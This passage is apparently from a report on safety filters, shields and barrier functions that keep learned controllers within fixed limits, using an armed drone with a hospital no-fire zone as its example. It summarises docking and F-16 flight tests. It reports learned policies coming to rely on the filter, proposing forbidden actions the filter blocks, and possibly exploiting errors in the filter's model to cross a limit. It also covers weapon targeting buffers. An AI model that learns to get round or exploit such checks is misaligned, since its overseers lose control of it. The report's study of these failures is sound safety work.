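Here k_desired is the command from the policy or pilot, k_backup is the command from the backup manoeuvre, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The software calculates λ from the margin h, the smallest amount by which the simulated backup path clears the limits. One formula they use is λ = e^(−βh), where the engineer chooses β. If h is in seconds and β is 0.5, then λ is about 0.007 at a margin of ten seconds, 0.37 at two seconds, and exactly 1 at zero.

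The proof depends on the formula's value at zero margin. An aircraft moves continuously, so it cannot leave the safe set without passing through the boundary, where h is zero. At that point the formula multiplies the policy's command by zero and the backup's by one. The backup keeps the aircraft inside from any state in the set, including those on the boundary, so the aircraft cannot leave whatever the policy commands.

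The theorem applies to a policy only if the desired command changes without jumps as the state changes, although the command may jump at particular moments in time. A network that switches targets when a score crosses a threshold doesn't strictly meet the condition on state changes. Engineers can hold its output steady between updates and treat it as a signal that changes with time, which the theorem allows.

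The blended filter belongs to a family of methods that use control barrier functions. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the more usual version. A function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and this limit shrinks to zero at the edge. If h is the distance to a line in metres and the limit is a tenth of h per second, the vehicle may approach at 100 metres per second when it is a kilometre away, at 10 when it is 100 metres away, and not at all on the line. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy chose.

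This version assumes that the controls are strong enough to obey the limit. Molnar and colleagues warn that simply clipping a command to what the aircraft can do forfeits the formal guarantee. The backup method avoids this problem because its simulated manoeuvre uses only turns the aircraft can fly. It also needs little computation, and *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) applied it to small aircraft whose processors could not run more demanding versions.

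Choosing whether to fire is a discrete decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts the shield, an existing way of enforcing rules on a running system, to systems that learn to make such decisions. The shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the learner and replace unsafe choices. The designers compute the shield in advance by treating the problem as a game against the environment. They find every state from which the shield can avoid a violation whatever the environment does, then remove any action that might lead out of those states.

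Their worked example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, letting in up to two litres a second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since six more litres could arrive before it can close. Opening it at 94 litres might make an overflow unavoidable, even though the tank is not yet overfull.

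For the hospital drone, the list might be "search", "hold", "fire at the launcher" and "fire at the truck". When the launcher is in the hospital car park, the shield deletes "fire at the launcher" and leaves the rest. The network may still give the launcher its highest score, but the drone can no longer fire at it.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation within its model of the environment and deletes no more actions than necessary. Oh and colleagues prove a similar result for filters in continuous settings, showing that the filtered system stays in the safe set, even during training, whatever sequence of policies the training algorithm produces.

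### How early a filter has to turn an aircraft

For an aircraft that cannot stop in the air, the invariant set depends on how tightly it can turn. The radius of a level turn is

R = V²/(g tan φ)

where V is speed, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 metres per second squared) and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, this gives 40,000/(9.81 × 1.73), or about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft heading straight at the line needs that much room to turn parallel to it, and the turn takes about 18 seconds. If it needs another two seconds to roll into the bank, it travels a further 400 metres first.

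A filter that first intervenes when the aircraft is one kilometre from the line is too late to prevent a crossing, even though the aircraft is still on the permitted side. Speed matters most because the distance needed to turn grows with the square of speed. At 100 metres per second, a turn with a 60-degree bank needs only about 590 metres. At 200 metres per second with a 30-degree bank, it needs about 7.1 kilometres.

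The safe distance from the line also depends on the aircraft's heading. An aircraft already flying parallel to the line needs no room to turn, while one approaching at 30 degrees to it needs R(1 − cos 30°), or about 320 metres. The filter can therefore let an aircraft fly along the boundary, even though it would have to turn away one approaching head-on kilometres earlier. A 20-metre-per-second tailwind would carry the head-on aircraft nearly 400 metres further during its turn, but Singletary and colleagues' model does not include wind.

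Civil regulators use the same formula. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025) suggests adding 3 metres for satellite positioning error, 3 for the drone's error in holding its position, 1 for map error, the distance flown during a one-second reaction, and the turn radius. A small fixed-wing drone flying at 30 metres per second with 30 degrees of bank would need 3 + 3 + 1 + 30 + 159 = 196 metres, most of it for the turn.

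Aircraft that can hover need less space. *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) enlarges no-go areas around bad weather by the turn radius for aeroplanes and by the stopping distance for helicopters, which is V²/2a, where V is speed and a is the rate of braking. A helicopter-type drone flying at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop.

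### A buffer for fire

A limit on fire needs a buffer that has nothing to do with the drone's turn radius. It depends on how far harm could reach from the point the software believes it is aiming at:

buffer = weapon effects + position error + target speed × time without control

In the opening example, which uses invented numbers, the 85-metre margin is made up of 70 metres for weapon effects and 15 for position error. That is enough for a stationary target. If the munition is following a truck moving at 15 metres per second and can disarm itself until two seconds before impact, the truck can travel another 30 metres after the last chance to abort. The buffer then becomes 70 + 15 + 30 = 115 metres.

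Position error is the part most likely to grow during a mission, for example when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The table assumes a permitted area two kilometres square with the hospital's 200-by-150-metre grounds at its centre. In the last column, the aim point must also stay at least one position error inside the area's outer edge, because the true aim point could otherwise fall outside it.

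| Position error | Buffer around hospital | Permitted area left outside the buffer | Left after allowing for the outer edge too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 115 m | 96% | 93% |
| 100 m | 200 m | 93% | 74% |
| 300 m | 400 m | 80% | 29% |
| 500 m | 600 m | 60% | 0% |

With an error of 500 metres, the hospital is still safe, but the drone has nowhere left to fire. A commander who won't accept this might fix the buffer at 115 metres despite the larger error. The software could then calculate an aim point 120 metres outside the grounds when the true point is on the operating theatre, and approve the shot.

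Barrier functions involve the same trade-off. An ordinary barrier function needs the exact state, and Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, strengthen it to work with an estimate. They prove that the vehicle stays in the original safe set if the error is small. If the error is larger, the vehicle is only guaranteed to stay in an inflated version of that set, so it may cross the line by up to a calculable distance. For the hospital, this means the effective boundary lies inside the protected area marked on the map. Their filter can run without anyone knowing how large the error is, but working out which guarantee applies requires an upper bound on the error.

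*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) takes a stricter approach, combining a known error bound with a backup manoeuvre. As long as the bound is correct, the vehicle stays in the original set. But Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that such a filter may not exist even where an ordinary one does. If the error is large enough, there may be no command that is safe for every place the vehicle might be.

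Both results need a bound that the error never exceeds, but makers of navigation equipment often quote one that holds only 95 per cent of the time. Errors can also accumulate. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) shows the track of a reconnaissance drone that briefly crossed its geofence several times, and suggests flawed position estimates as a possible cause. A weapon could widen its buffer whenever its navigation unit reports a larger error. This would help against jamming, but a false satellite signal can shift the calculated position while the reported error stays small.

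### What the proofs assume

The guarantee rests on five assumptions: a correct model of how the vehicle or munition moves, a known position or a reliable bound on its error, a correct map, a safe action that is always available, and a filter that the policy cannot alter. If any of these is false, the proof is still valid but may not apply to the drone.

Every model simplifies the system it describes. Singletary and colleagues treat the aircraft as a single point with eight state variables, and they state that the safety assurance depends on that choice. In their F-16 tests, the measured g-force briefly passed its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. A designer can absorb small mismatches with extra margin, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee is invalid once the real system departs significantly from its model.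 The theorem by Oh and colleagues also requires the dynamics to stay the same over time, so it does not cover a drone that loses part of a wing to gunfire.

A shield's guarantee also depends on its model of the environment. When Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield, they count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield, because it only has to work in environments that fit the model. If the designers assumed that trucks never exceed 15 metres per second and one drives at 25, the guarantee no longer applies.

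The proof assumes that the map is correct. If someone enters a hospital's coordinates wrongly, the filter will reliably protect the wrong place, and outdated databases have caused errors of this kind in real strikes. A larger buffer helps when an outline is ten metres out of place, but not when a clinic is missing from the map.

There may be no safe action. Suppose planners require an aircraft to stay within the two-kilometre square. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, its turning circle is 4.7 kilometres across, too wide for the square. If it cannot slow down or bank more steeply, the control invariant set is empty, and no filter can keep it inside. A slower drone can turn within the square, but a filter can keep it there only if the operator launches it from a state inside the set. The proof does not cover a vehicle that starts too close to the line and heading towards it.

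Engineers have most control over the filter's independence. For civil drones in higher-risk operations, FOCA requires that no single failure take the aircraft outside its safety buffer. One common way to comply is to add a separate system, triggered independently of the autopilot, that ends the flight, for example by cutting the motors. FOCA also requires that these drones leave their planned volume no more often than a rate below once per 10,000 flight hours, while it assumes that an off-the-shelf drone fails about once per 100. A weapon's filter would need comparable separation, with its own processor, its own memory and position data that the network cannot change.

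Some researchers train the filter itself, because calculating it exactly is too slow for complicated systems, but this gives up part of the guarantee. When Oh and colleagues used a neural network to judge which states were safe, some violations occurred, though fewer than with the unfiltered methods they tested. *FAITH* (2026), which trains both a filter and a backup policy, acknowledges that its safety lemma does not guarantee the behaviour of the deployed controller, because the learned filter only approximates the ideal one.

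The filter also has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a learner that receives the normal reward whenever the filter replaces its unsafe action with a safe one. That reward doesn't discourage the learner from proposing unsafe actions, so they may become part of its final policy. An officer who watched a drone complete a hundred missions without a violation might conclude that the network had learned not to fire into the hospital grounds, when the filter had been blocking the shots it proposed.

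### Holding fire as a fallback

Holding fire is usually a much easier backup than flying a safe path. An aeroplane approaching a line needs space, time and working controls to turn away, but a drone can keep an unreleased munition on board at any speed, in any attitude and with almost no information. If the rule limits only where fire lands, every state with no munition in flight is safe, and holding fire keeps the drone in such a state. The proof then requires only one check at the moment of release, rather than a difficult search for an invariant set.

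A filter can also hold fire when it has lost its position and cannot determine which way to turn an aircraft. Holding fire is safe only with respect to the no-fire rule. If the weapon is defending a ship against an incoming missile, holding fire may lead to the crew's deaths.

After release, the munition is a vehicle with its own invariant set, and not firing is no longer an option. Suppose it is diving at a truck that has just reached the hospital gate, and it can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared. To move its impact point 85 metres away, it needs about 2.9 seconds, since ½ × 20 × 2.9² is roughly 84. With less time than that, steering cannot protect the hospital, and the munition needs a way to disarm its warhead. Even a disarmed munition hits something at high speed. An unguided shell has no backup after it leaves the barrel, so its guarantee must come entirely from the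 check before firing.

A loitering munition has a related problem. It can hold fire for an hour, but then its battery runs down and it has to land or crash. FOCA's simplest rule for civil drones sets aside a strip of ground as wide as the drone's maximum height plus half its own size, or about 120 metres for a small drone with a 120-metre ceiling. A fixed-wing drone can glide further. *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, guidance from the UK aviation regulator (CAA), mentions glide ratio as a possible factor for such drones. One that travels ten metres forward for each metre it falls could cover 1,200 metres from that height.

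A parachute softens the landing but can make it harder to control where the drone lands. FOCA's formula adds the distance the drone travels forward while the parachute opens to the distance it then drifts with the wind. A drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres if its parachute takes two seconds to open. If it then descends from 120 metres at 6 metres per second in a 10-metre-per-second wind, it drifts another 200 metres, so the strip is 260 metres wide. For an armed drone, planners would have to reserve this ground in advance, keep enough battery for the drone to reach it, and make sure the warhead could not explode there.

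### Errors inside the permitted area

A filter that meets all five assumptions still leaves the policy free outside the zone, by design. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, and Oh and colleagues prove that a learner with a perfect filter performs as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the rule. Both results are useful for a robot that has to finish a task. In a weapon, they mean that the filter allows a mistaken attack on a bus just as it allows a correct attack on a launcher, provided both are outside the zone.

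Fixed exclusion zones block attacks inside them but do not reduce the recogniser's errors elsewhere. Suppose a drone sweeps a town once and examines 400 civilian vehicles. If its recogniser mistakes 0.5 per cent of them for launchers, it wrongly selects 400 × 0.005 = 2 vehicles on average. If planners then draw exclusion zones that contain 30 per cent of the vehicles, the filter blocks attacks on those 120, but the drone still wrongly selects an average of 280 × 0.005 = 1.4 vehicles among the other 280.

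The zones have reduced the number of people at risk by 30 per cent, but a family driving outside them still has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrongly selected. If the mistakes are independent, the drone will wrongly select at least one vehicle outside the zones in about three sweeps out of four. To reduce the average number of wrong selections to 0.1 per sweep with zones alone, planners would have to cover 95 per cent of the vehicles. A recogniser with a tenth of the error rate would reduce it to 0.2 without any zones.

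Zones can increase the share of attacks that are mistaken. Suppose the town also contains two real launchers and the recogniser finds each with probability 0.9. If both are outside the zones, the drone selects 1.8 launchers and 1.4 civilian vehicles on average, so about 44 per cent of its selections are wrong. If one crew then moves its launcher into the hospital's no-fire zone, the drone selects only 0.9 launchers on average but still 1.4 civilian vehicles, and the share of wrong selections rises to about 61 per cent.

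A designer cannot add "never attack a bus" to the filter in the same way as a no-fire polygon, because the filter would need a recogniser to identify buses. The proof would then cover only objects that the recogniser labels as buses, so it would not cover a bus mislabelled as a launcher.

Time and the number of shots are easier to limit because a clock and a counter don't depend on recognition. A shield could delete "fire" from the list after 20 minutes or after a single shot, and the same kind of proof would apply. A one-shot limit guarantees that the drone makes at most one wrong attack. If both launchers are outside the zones and the drone picks at random among the candidates it has selected, the chance that its one shot is aimed at a civilian vehicle would still be about 37 per cent. That is lower than 44 per cent because a sweep with many false matches still produces only one shot.

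## Simulation and flight tests of learned controllers behind fixed limits

A proof about a filter covers every command a policy could give, so tests are most useful for checking what the proof assumes or leaves out. Flight tests can show how far a real aircraft departs from its model, and simulations can show what a policy learns while a filter keeps correcting it. Researchers have run such tests on simulated spacecraft and drones and on a real fighter jet. The limits in these tests all applied to how or where the vehicle moved, and none applied to where a learned policy could fire.

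### Agents trained with the filter on

A policy that trains behind a filter may come to rely on it instead of learning the limit. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to test this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes part of a system, in this case the filter, to see what difference it makes.

The agents learned three simulated tasks. In one, a motor has to keep a pendulum within one radian (57 degrees) of upright. In the other two, one in two dimensions and one in three, a small spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

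Hamilton and colleagues compared four filters on the docking tasks. Two of them switch to a backup controller at the last moment, and two make the smallest change that keeps the command safe. Within each pair, one filter uses a safe set that engineers wrote in advance and the other simulates the backup controller. For every combination of task, filter and training method, they trained ten agents from different random starting points. They then ran each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without.

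The table gives results for docking in two dimensions with a filter that simulates the backup and switches to it. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm. The last column gives the average number of time steps per run that the agent spent over the speed limit, out of the average run length.

| How the agents trained | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps over the limit, filter off |
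|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 of 321 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking the limit | 91% | 93% | 1 of 697 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 of 176 |
| Filter, penalty for each correction | 73% | 46% | 148 of 415 |
| Filter, its commands recorded as the agent's own | 2% | 0% | 90 of 133 |

Training behind the filter without a penalty did not teach the agents to stay below the speed limit. These agents looked like the best of the five groups while the filter was on, but they broke the limit in 84 per cent of their steps when it was off. Agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, and so with no information about the limit, broke it in 45 per cent.

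Docking rates alone can hide an agent's dependence on the filter. When Hamilton and colleagues used the switching filter with the safe set written in advance, agents trained without a penalty docked in 85 per cent of runs with the filter and 83 per cent without it. But without it they were speeding for 155 of every 230 steps. The equivalent in a weapon would be a drone that destroys as many launchers without its filter as with it, because without the filter it also fires into hospital grounds.

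Penalising agents for each correction sometimes kept them from depending on the filter. Penalised agents trained with that same filter docked in 89 per cent of runs without it and broke the limit about once per run. Penalised agents trained with a filter that makes the smallest change needed still broke the limit 153 times per run when tested without it. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent, and that which ones do depends partly on the random starting point of training.

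The penalty was also very small: an agent lost 0.001 points for each corrected step and gained 1 point for docking. Agents trained without a filter lost at least 0.1 points for each step over the limit. Training also discounted later rewards, so a point earned 100 steps later counted for about a third of a point. An agent could therefore gain more by hurrying than it lost through corrections. A larger penalty might have changed the result, but the researchers left that question to later work.

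The pendulum agents mostly still worked without the filter. PPO agents trained behind the filter, with or without a penalty, kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps after the researchers removed it. This is likely because the reward is highest when the pendulum is upright, which is also as far as possible from the forbidden angle. In the docking task, by contrast, the reward favors speed, which the limit restricts. A targeting policy is more like the docking agent, since it assigns a launcher in a hospital car park the same value as one anywhere else.

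Filters can also prevent agents from completing their task. In three-dimensional docking, one of the smallest-change filters intervened at every step. Agents trained without the filter, but with a penalty for breaking the limit, docked in 80 per cent of runs with it off and 3 per cent with it on.

These results date from 2022 and come from small networks on simple tasks. They are also weak evidence about SAC, the second algorithm in the study, because SAC agents hardly ever docked under rewards that had been chosen with PPO in mind. Hamilton and colleagues were still unusually careful for their field. When they tried to replicate earlier work on safe learning from the original code, they found comparisons that favoured the new method, for example by giving it easier starting positions. Almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared once they corrected for this.

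### Why correction alone does not teach the limit

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using records of what the agent observed, what it commanded and what reward followed. In the docking study's simplest filtered version, the record keeps the agent's command even when the filter has replaced it. Suppose the agent commands full thrust towards the other spacecraft, but the filter brakes instead. The spacecraft drifts safely closer and earns a small reward for progress, which the record pairs with full thrust. Because the filter prevents bad outcomes, none appear in the records.

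In the hospital example, suppose the only target in view is the launcher in the car park. The score is 0 whether the drone's policy proposes a shot or a hold, because the filter replaces the shot with a hold. Training therefore doesn't favor either proposal. If the truck is also present, on the open road, a shot at it scores 36, so training does move the policy away from the launcher, but only because shooting the truck scores higher. On a night with no truck, the policy may propose the forbidden shot every time.

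A penalty of one point for each blocked proposal breaks the tie, since proposing the shot now scores −1 and holding scores 0. The penalty has the weaknesses of training penalties described earlier, but the filter still blocks any shot the penalty fails to discourage. Hamilton and colleagues found combining the penalty with the filter the most effective method for training that has to stay safe throughout.

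Recording the filter's command as though the agent had chosen it worked badly with PPO. In most of the docking experiments, agents trained this way never docked, and in the pendulum task they lasted an average of 65 out of 200 steps without the filter. The researchers suggest that constant correction near the boundary kept the agents from trying enough alternatives to improve.

A dependent policy does no harm while the filter works, but it can if someone turns the filter off or narrows it. Doctrine lets headquarters approve fire into a no-fire area for one mission, and a technician could implement that approval by disabling the whole check instead of lifting the restriction on one polygon. The drone would then fly with a policy that may have been proposing shots at every hospital in the district. Logging the blocked proposals would reveal this in advance and would take little effort.

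A safety filter causes a different problem for a controller that keeps learning in flight. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a learned component that corrects a conventional autopilot whenever the aircraft departs from the expected response. When the filter overrides a command to limit roll or pitch, the aircraft also departs from that response, so the learned component increases its correction and the filter has to override it again. In the tests, the learned component's parameters grew until they hit a preset cap, which could make the aircraft less stable.

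The remedy in that work is to subtract the filter's effect before the learner calculates its error, so that it does not learn to undo the filter's corrections. The docking agents needed the opposite, a penalty whenever the filter corrected them, because they decide what to do and have to learn that some choices are forbidden. The adaptive autopilot only makes the aircraft follow orders, which the filter has changed. Freezing the network before take-off also prevents the autopilot from learning to undo the corrections.

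### A learned switch at a geofence

Deciding when to intervene is hard if intervention ends the mission. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) studied a simulated small six-rotor drone whose fallback was to stop its motors and open a parachute. A conventional autopilot flew the drone along a planned path inside a box-shaped geofence. They used learning only for the switch that controls when the parachute opens.

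They compared it with a rule an engineer might write by hand, which opens the parachute whenever the drone comes within a fixed distance of the fence. Each simulated flight had a random wind, which would carry the drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights if nothing intervened. A long threshold distance stops more of those drones from leaving but also ends many flights that would have stayed inside.

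A fixed distance threshold does not account for where the drone is heading. At 20 metres from the fence and 10 metres per second, a drone flying straight out needs its parachute immediately, while one flying parallel to the fence may not need it at all. A threshold of 25 metres ends both flights, and a threshold of 15 metres lets both continue. The learned switch could tell these cases apart because it used the drone's distance from the fence, its velocity and the wind. Its formula was a weighted sum of nine quantities, picked from a simulation with more than 250 variables. Lazarus and colleagues chose this simple form over a neural network because people would have to verify it.

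The switch was awkward to train because reinforcement learning normally tries random actions to discover what works, and a random parachute opening ends the flight. With a 1 per cent chance of opening at each step, fewer than 1 in 100 flights of 500 steps would finish without a random opening. The first learned switches opened the parachute on every flight. The researchers solved this by starting the training from flights made under the fixed-distance rule.

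They then varied the settings of both switches and plotted how often each opened the parachute against how often the drone stayed inside the fence. Across the whole range, the learned switch kept the drone inside more often for the same number of missions cut short.

However, the fixed-distance rule was a weak baseline. The experiment did not include a filter built on a control invariant set, which already accounts for speed and heading. The simulation applied the parachute's drag only to vertical motion, so it did not model the canopy's drift in the wind.

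The learned switch is also trained to weigh violations against ending the flight early. Lazarus and colleagues gave it a score of −1 for leaving the fence and −α for opening the parachute, where α is adjustable. Ignoring later steps, opening the parachute scores better only if the chance of leaving exceeds α. With α at 0.1, training favours continuing any flight with less than a 10 per cent chance of crossing the fence. Nobody would describe a hospital's no-fire zone in terms of an acceptable chance of violation. The switch stops changing once its developers freeze it, but it still accepts some risk of crossing the fence in order to complete more missions.

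Miller and colleagues later trained a switch without making that trade-off. They changed the rewards so that, within their model, an optimal switch that scores zero or more never reaches a forbidden state, which lets engineers use the score to test for safety. In most of their simulated aircraft scenarios, this switch let the untrusted controller fly significantly more of the time than existing methods did.

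False alarms matter less when the check only blocks firing. A false alarm ended the hexarotor's whole mission, but a drone stopped at the moment of release loses only one shot and can look for another target. An army can therefore accept the false alarms that come with a simple, cautious fixed distance around the hospital, and it has much less reason to replace that distance with a learned switch.

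### When the filter cannot observe everything

A filter acts on sensor readings that may not determine the true state, a problem engineers call partial observability. Position error is one form of it. A constant buffer can absorb position error if the error stays within a known bound, but other gaps between the readings and the true state grow with time.

Suppose a munition is following a truck when smoke hides the truck 300 metres from the hospital grounds. The truck's top speed is 15 metres per second and the filter's margin is 85 metres, so the truck could reach the margin after (300 − 85)/15, or about 14 seconds. A filter that tracks only a best guess, such as that the truck has continued along the road away from the hospital, will let the munition carry on. To keep its guarantee, the filter has to track every position the truck could have reached and divert the munition before any of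 them lies inside the margin. If the smoke clears after 10 seconds and the truck has not moved, the set of possible positions shrinks to a single point and the 14-second count starts again.

Miller and colleagues describe the equivalent for aircraft. Instead of simulating a single path, their software computes all the states reachable from every starting state that fits the measurement. This makes the filter more cautious, because it must refuse a command that would be unsafe in any possible state. The drone will therefore refuse some lawful shots at trucks that are not near the hospital, because its measurements can't rule out that they are.

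The policy may observe less than the filter does, which limits what training can achieve. If the policy receives only camera images, a launcher just inside the hospital's zone looks the same as one just outside it, yet the filter blocks a shot at the first and passes a shot at the second. Suppose 30 per cent of launchers are inside zones, a permitted shot earns 80 points on average, and each blocked proposal loses *P* points. Proposing a shot at every launcher then scores an average of 0.7 × 80 − 0.3*P* per launcher, so the best policy proposes every shot if *P* is less than about 187 and none if it is more. No penalty can train this policy to hold fire only inside the zone, because its inputs don't show where the zone is. Its developers would have to give it the map and its position, or accept that it will always depend on the filter.

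The experiments above mostly avoided this difficulty. Hamilton and colleagues gave their agents complete information about the spacecraft's state and left noisy observations for future work. The hexarotor simulator included sensor biases and software that estimates position, but the researchers varied only the wind. The docking results are therefore close to a best case. Many of those agents did not learn the limit even though they could see their distance and speed, which was all the information they needed to learn it.

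Air-combat research has been moving towards harder conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the main US test aircraft for AI pilots did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. It also described plans at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to study air combat in which agents have incomplete information and conditions drift away from those in training. In April 2026, the same aircraft flew intercepts using live data from an infrared sensor, which shows a target's direction but does not directly measure its distance. Those flights tested whether an agent could work from such data, not whether a filter could use it to enforce a limit.

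### A pilot attacks the fence

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their blended filter on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. They completed 14 test points over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. To their knowledge, no filter of this family had previously flown on a full-sized fixed-wing aircraft.

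A human pilot supplied the commands and had instructions to break the limits. For the altitude test, the filter had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, about 5,700 to 6,900 metres. The pilot kept trying to climb past the upper limit and then to descend past the lower one. The jet stayed within the band, and the filter returned control as soon as the pilot steered away from a limit.

To test the geofence, the pilot flew straight at a line on the map. The filter's backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. As the distance shrank, the filter gradually took over and banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the line. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side, but the filter held almost complete control and cancelled the attempts. In later tests the pilot approached the fence and the altitude floor together, turned away and flew at the fence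 again with the jet banked at 75 degrees, and in one case kept trying for ten minutes. The jet did not cross the fence in any of these tests.

The jet exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. A filter that protects a hospital would need a separate allowance in its buffer for the equivalent error, based on measurements of the real weapon.

The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them, because the filter blends its backup's commands with the pilot's. Suppose the filter has 80 per cent of the control and its backup commands a roll of 20 degrees per second away from the fence, while the pilot commands 80 degrees per second towards it. The blended roll rate is 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 20 = 0, so the jet keeps its present bank and continues towards the fence. The filter's share then rises until its command outweighs the pilot's. When the jet moves away,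 the share falls and the pilot can push it back again. The same cycle in pitch causes the bobbing.

Singletary and colleagues could have damped the motion by making the filter take over more sharply, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control near the boundary. Designers of an uncrewed weapon have no pilot to accommodate, so they can choose the sharper setting, although the filter will then interfere more with the learned policy's manoeuvres.

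Some side effects came from quantities the filter did not limit. The jet lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the researchers propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. The filter also intervened earlier than necessary above the altitude floor, which wasted usable airspace.

The filter's 14 successes in 14 attempts are encouraging, but the sample is small. A filter that failed on 19 per cent of such attempts would still succeed 14 times in a row about one time in 20. The Swiss standard for riskier civil drones allows less than one exit per 10,000 flight hours, and demonstrating that through flight tests alone would take about 30,000 hours without an exit. The main support for the filter is therefore the proof, while the flights support the claim that its simplified model is close enough to a real jet under those conditions. Singletary also runs a company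 that develops this kind of safety software, so a test by an independent team would add more evidence than another test by the same team.

The pilot tested the filter hard, but not in the same way a learned policy would. A person tries the few ways of crossing the fence that come to mind, then tires. Reinforcement learning can try millions in a simulator, and if an error in the filter's model lets the aircraft reach a valuable target just across the line, the policy may learn to exploit it. A network can also reverse its commands many times a second, faster than a pilot can move the stick. The proof covers both pilot and policy as long as its assumptions hold, so these differences matter only when the assumptions fail, a case the flights did not test.

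They also did not test a limit on firing. The filter kept the aircraft out of an area, as a no-fly zone would, and there was no weapon for it to restrain.

### Learned pilots and operator limits

Molnar and colleagues had replaced the pilot with a learned controller in a 2024 simulation. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a detailed model of the VISTA, built from flight-test data, by setting the engine power, roll rate and g-force. A filter designed on a much simpler model adjusted those commands to keep the aircraft clear of geofences and another aircraft. The combination worked in the simulated flights, but the researchers had to tune the filter's parameters to keep its commands within what the aircraft could do. Such tuning gives less assurance about flights they did not simulate. Still, the experiment is closer to the subject than the 2024 flights in one respect,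 because the controller behind the geofence had learned its behaviour.

Another approach builds the geofence into the network. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026) trained two such designs to imitate a conventional controller for a fixed-wing aircraft, using 300-second simulated flights from ten random safe starting states. Both left the desired path to avoid the geofences. The newer design took less time to train and to run, and running time matters on a small drone's processor. But an army that retrains such a network has to check the limit again, which it wouldn't have to do if a separate filter enforced the limit.

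Machine-learning agents flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in mock dogfights in 2023 under a DARPA programme. The U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* credits the programme with breaking a significant barrier in combat aviation. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, mock dogfights between aircraft within sight of each other are now routine, and the next step is combat at longer range.

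Another series of tests used an agent trained to evade missiles. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin trained it in hours, on billions of simulated missions, to perform manoeuvres at the edge of what the aircraft can do. When the system detected a simulated missile launch, the agent took control and flew the escape without the pilot touching the stick. Army Recognition adds that a safety crew stood ready to intervene. If the best way to dodge a missile crosses a geofence, the filter will force a worse manoeuvre, and the aircraft may be lost. A designer therefore has to decide beforehand whether the limit still applies when the aircraft is in danger.

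Two test programmes in April 2026 tested learned flying and operator limits on the X-62A. In HAVE HEAT, AI agents used an infrared sensor to find and intercept other aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights. HAVE HOLIDAYS is more relevant to exclusion zones. The Air Force Test Center states that it included an autonomous agent from an outside supplier and tests of "enhanced safety rules" intended to keep autonomous vehicles within user-set limits.

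That is close to the combination in question, but the public description lacks details that would make it strong evidence. It does not identify the outside agent as learned, and it lists the agent alongside the safety rules without explaining whether the rules had to restrain it. Bennet (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*, describes the limits only as "operator-defined" and gives no count of attempted or actual violations. If the agent never approached a limit, the flights would show whether the software ran properly on the aircraft, but little about whether it could restrain a policy whose objective favored crossing one.

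More aircraft are becoming available for such tests. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown an F-16 from a group of standard jets converted for this research. A pilot on board can change between human and AI control with a switch. Until then, much of this work had depended on the single X-62A, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* called testing on it too slow and expensive for a plan to build more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft. With more aircraft, researchers could repeat one geofence test with many agents and estimate a failure rate instead of reporting a handful of successes.

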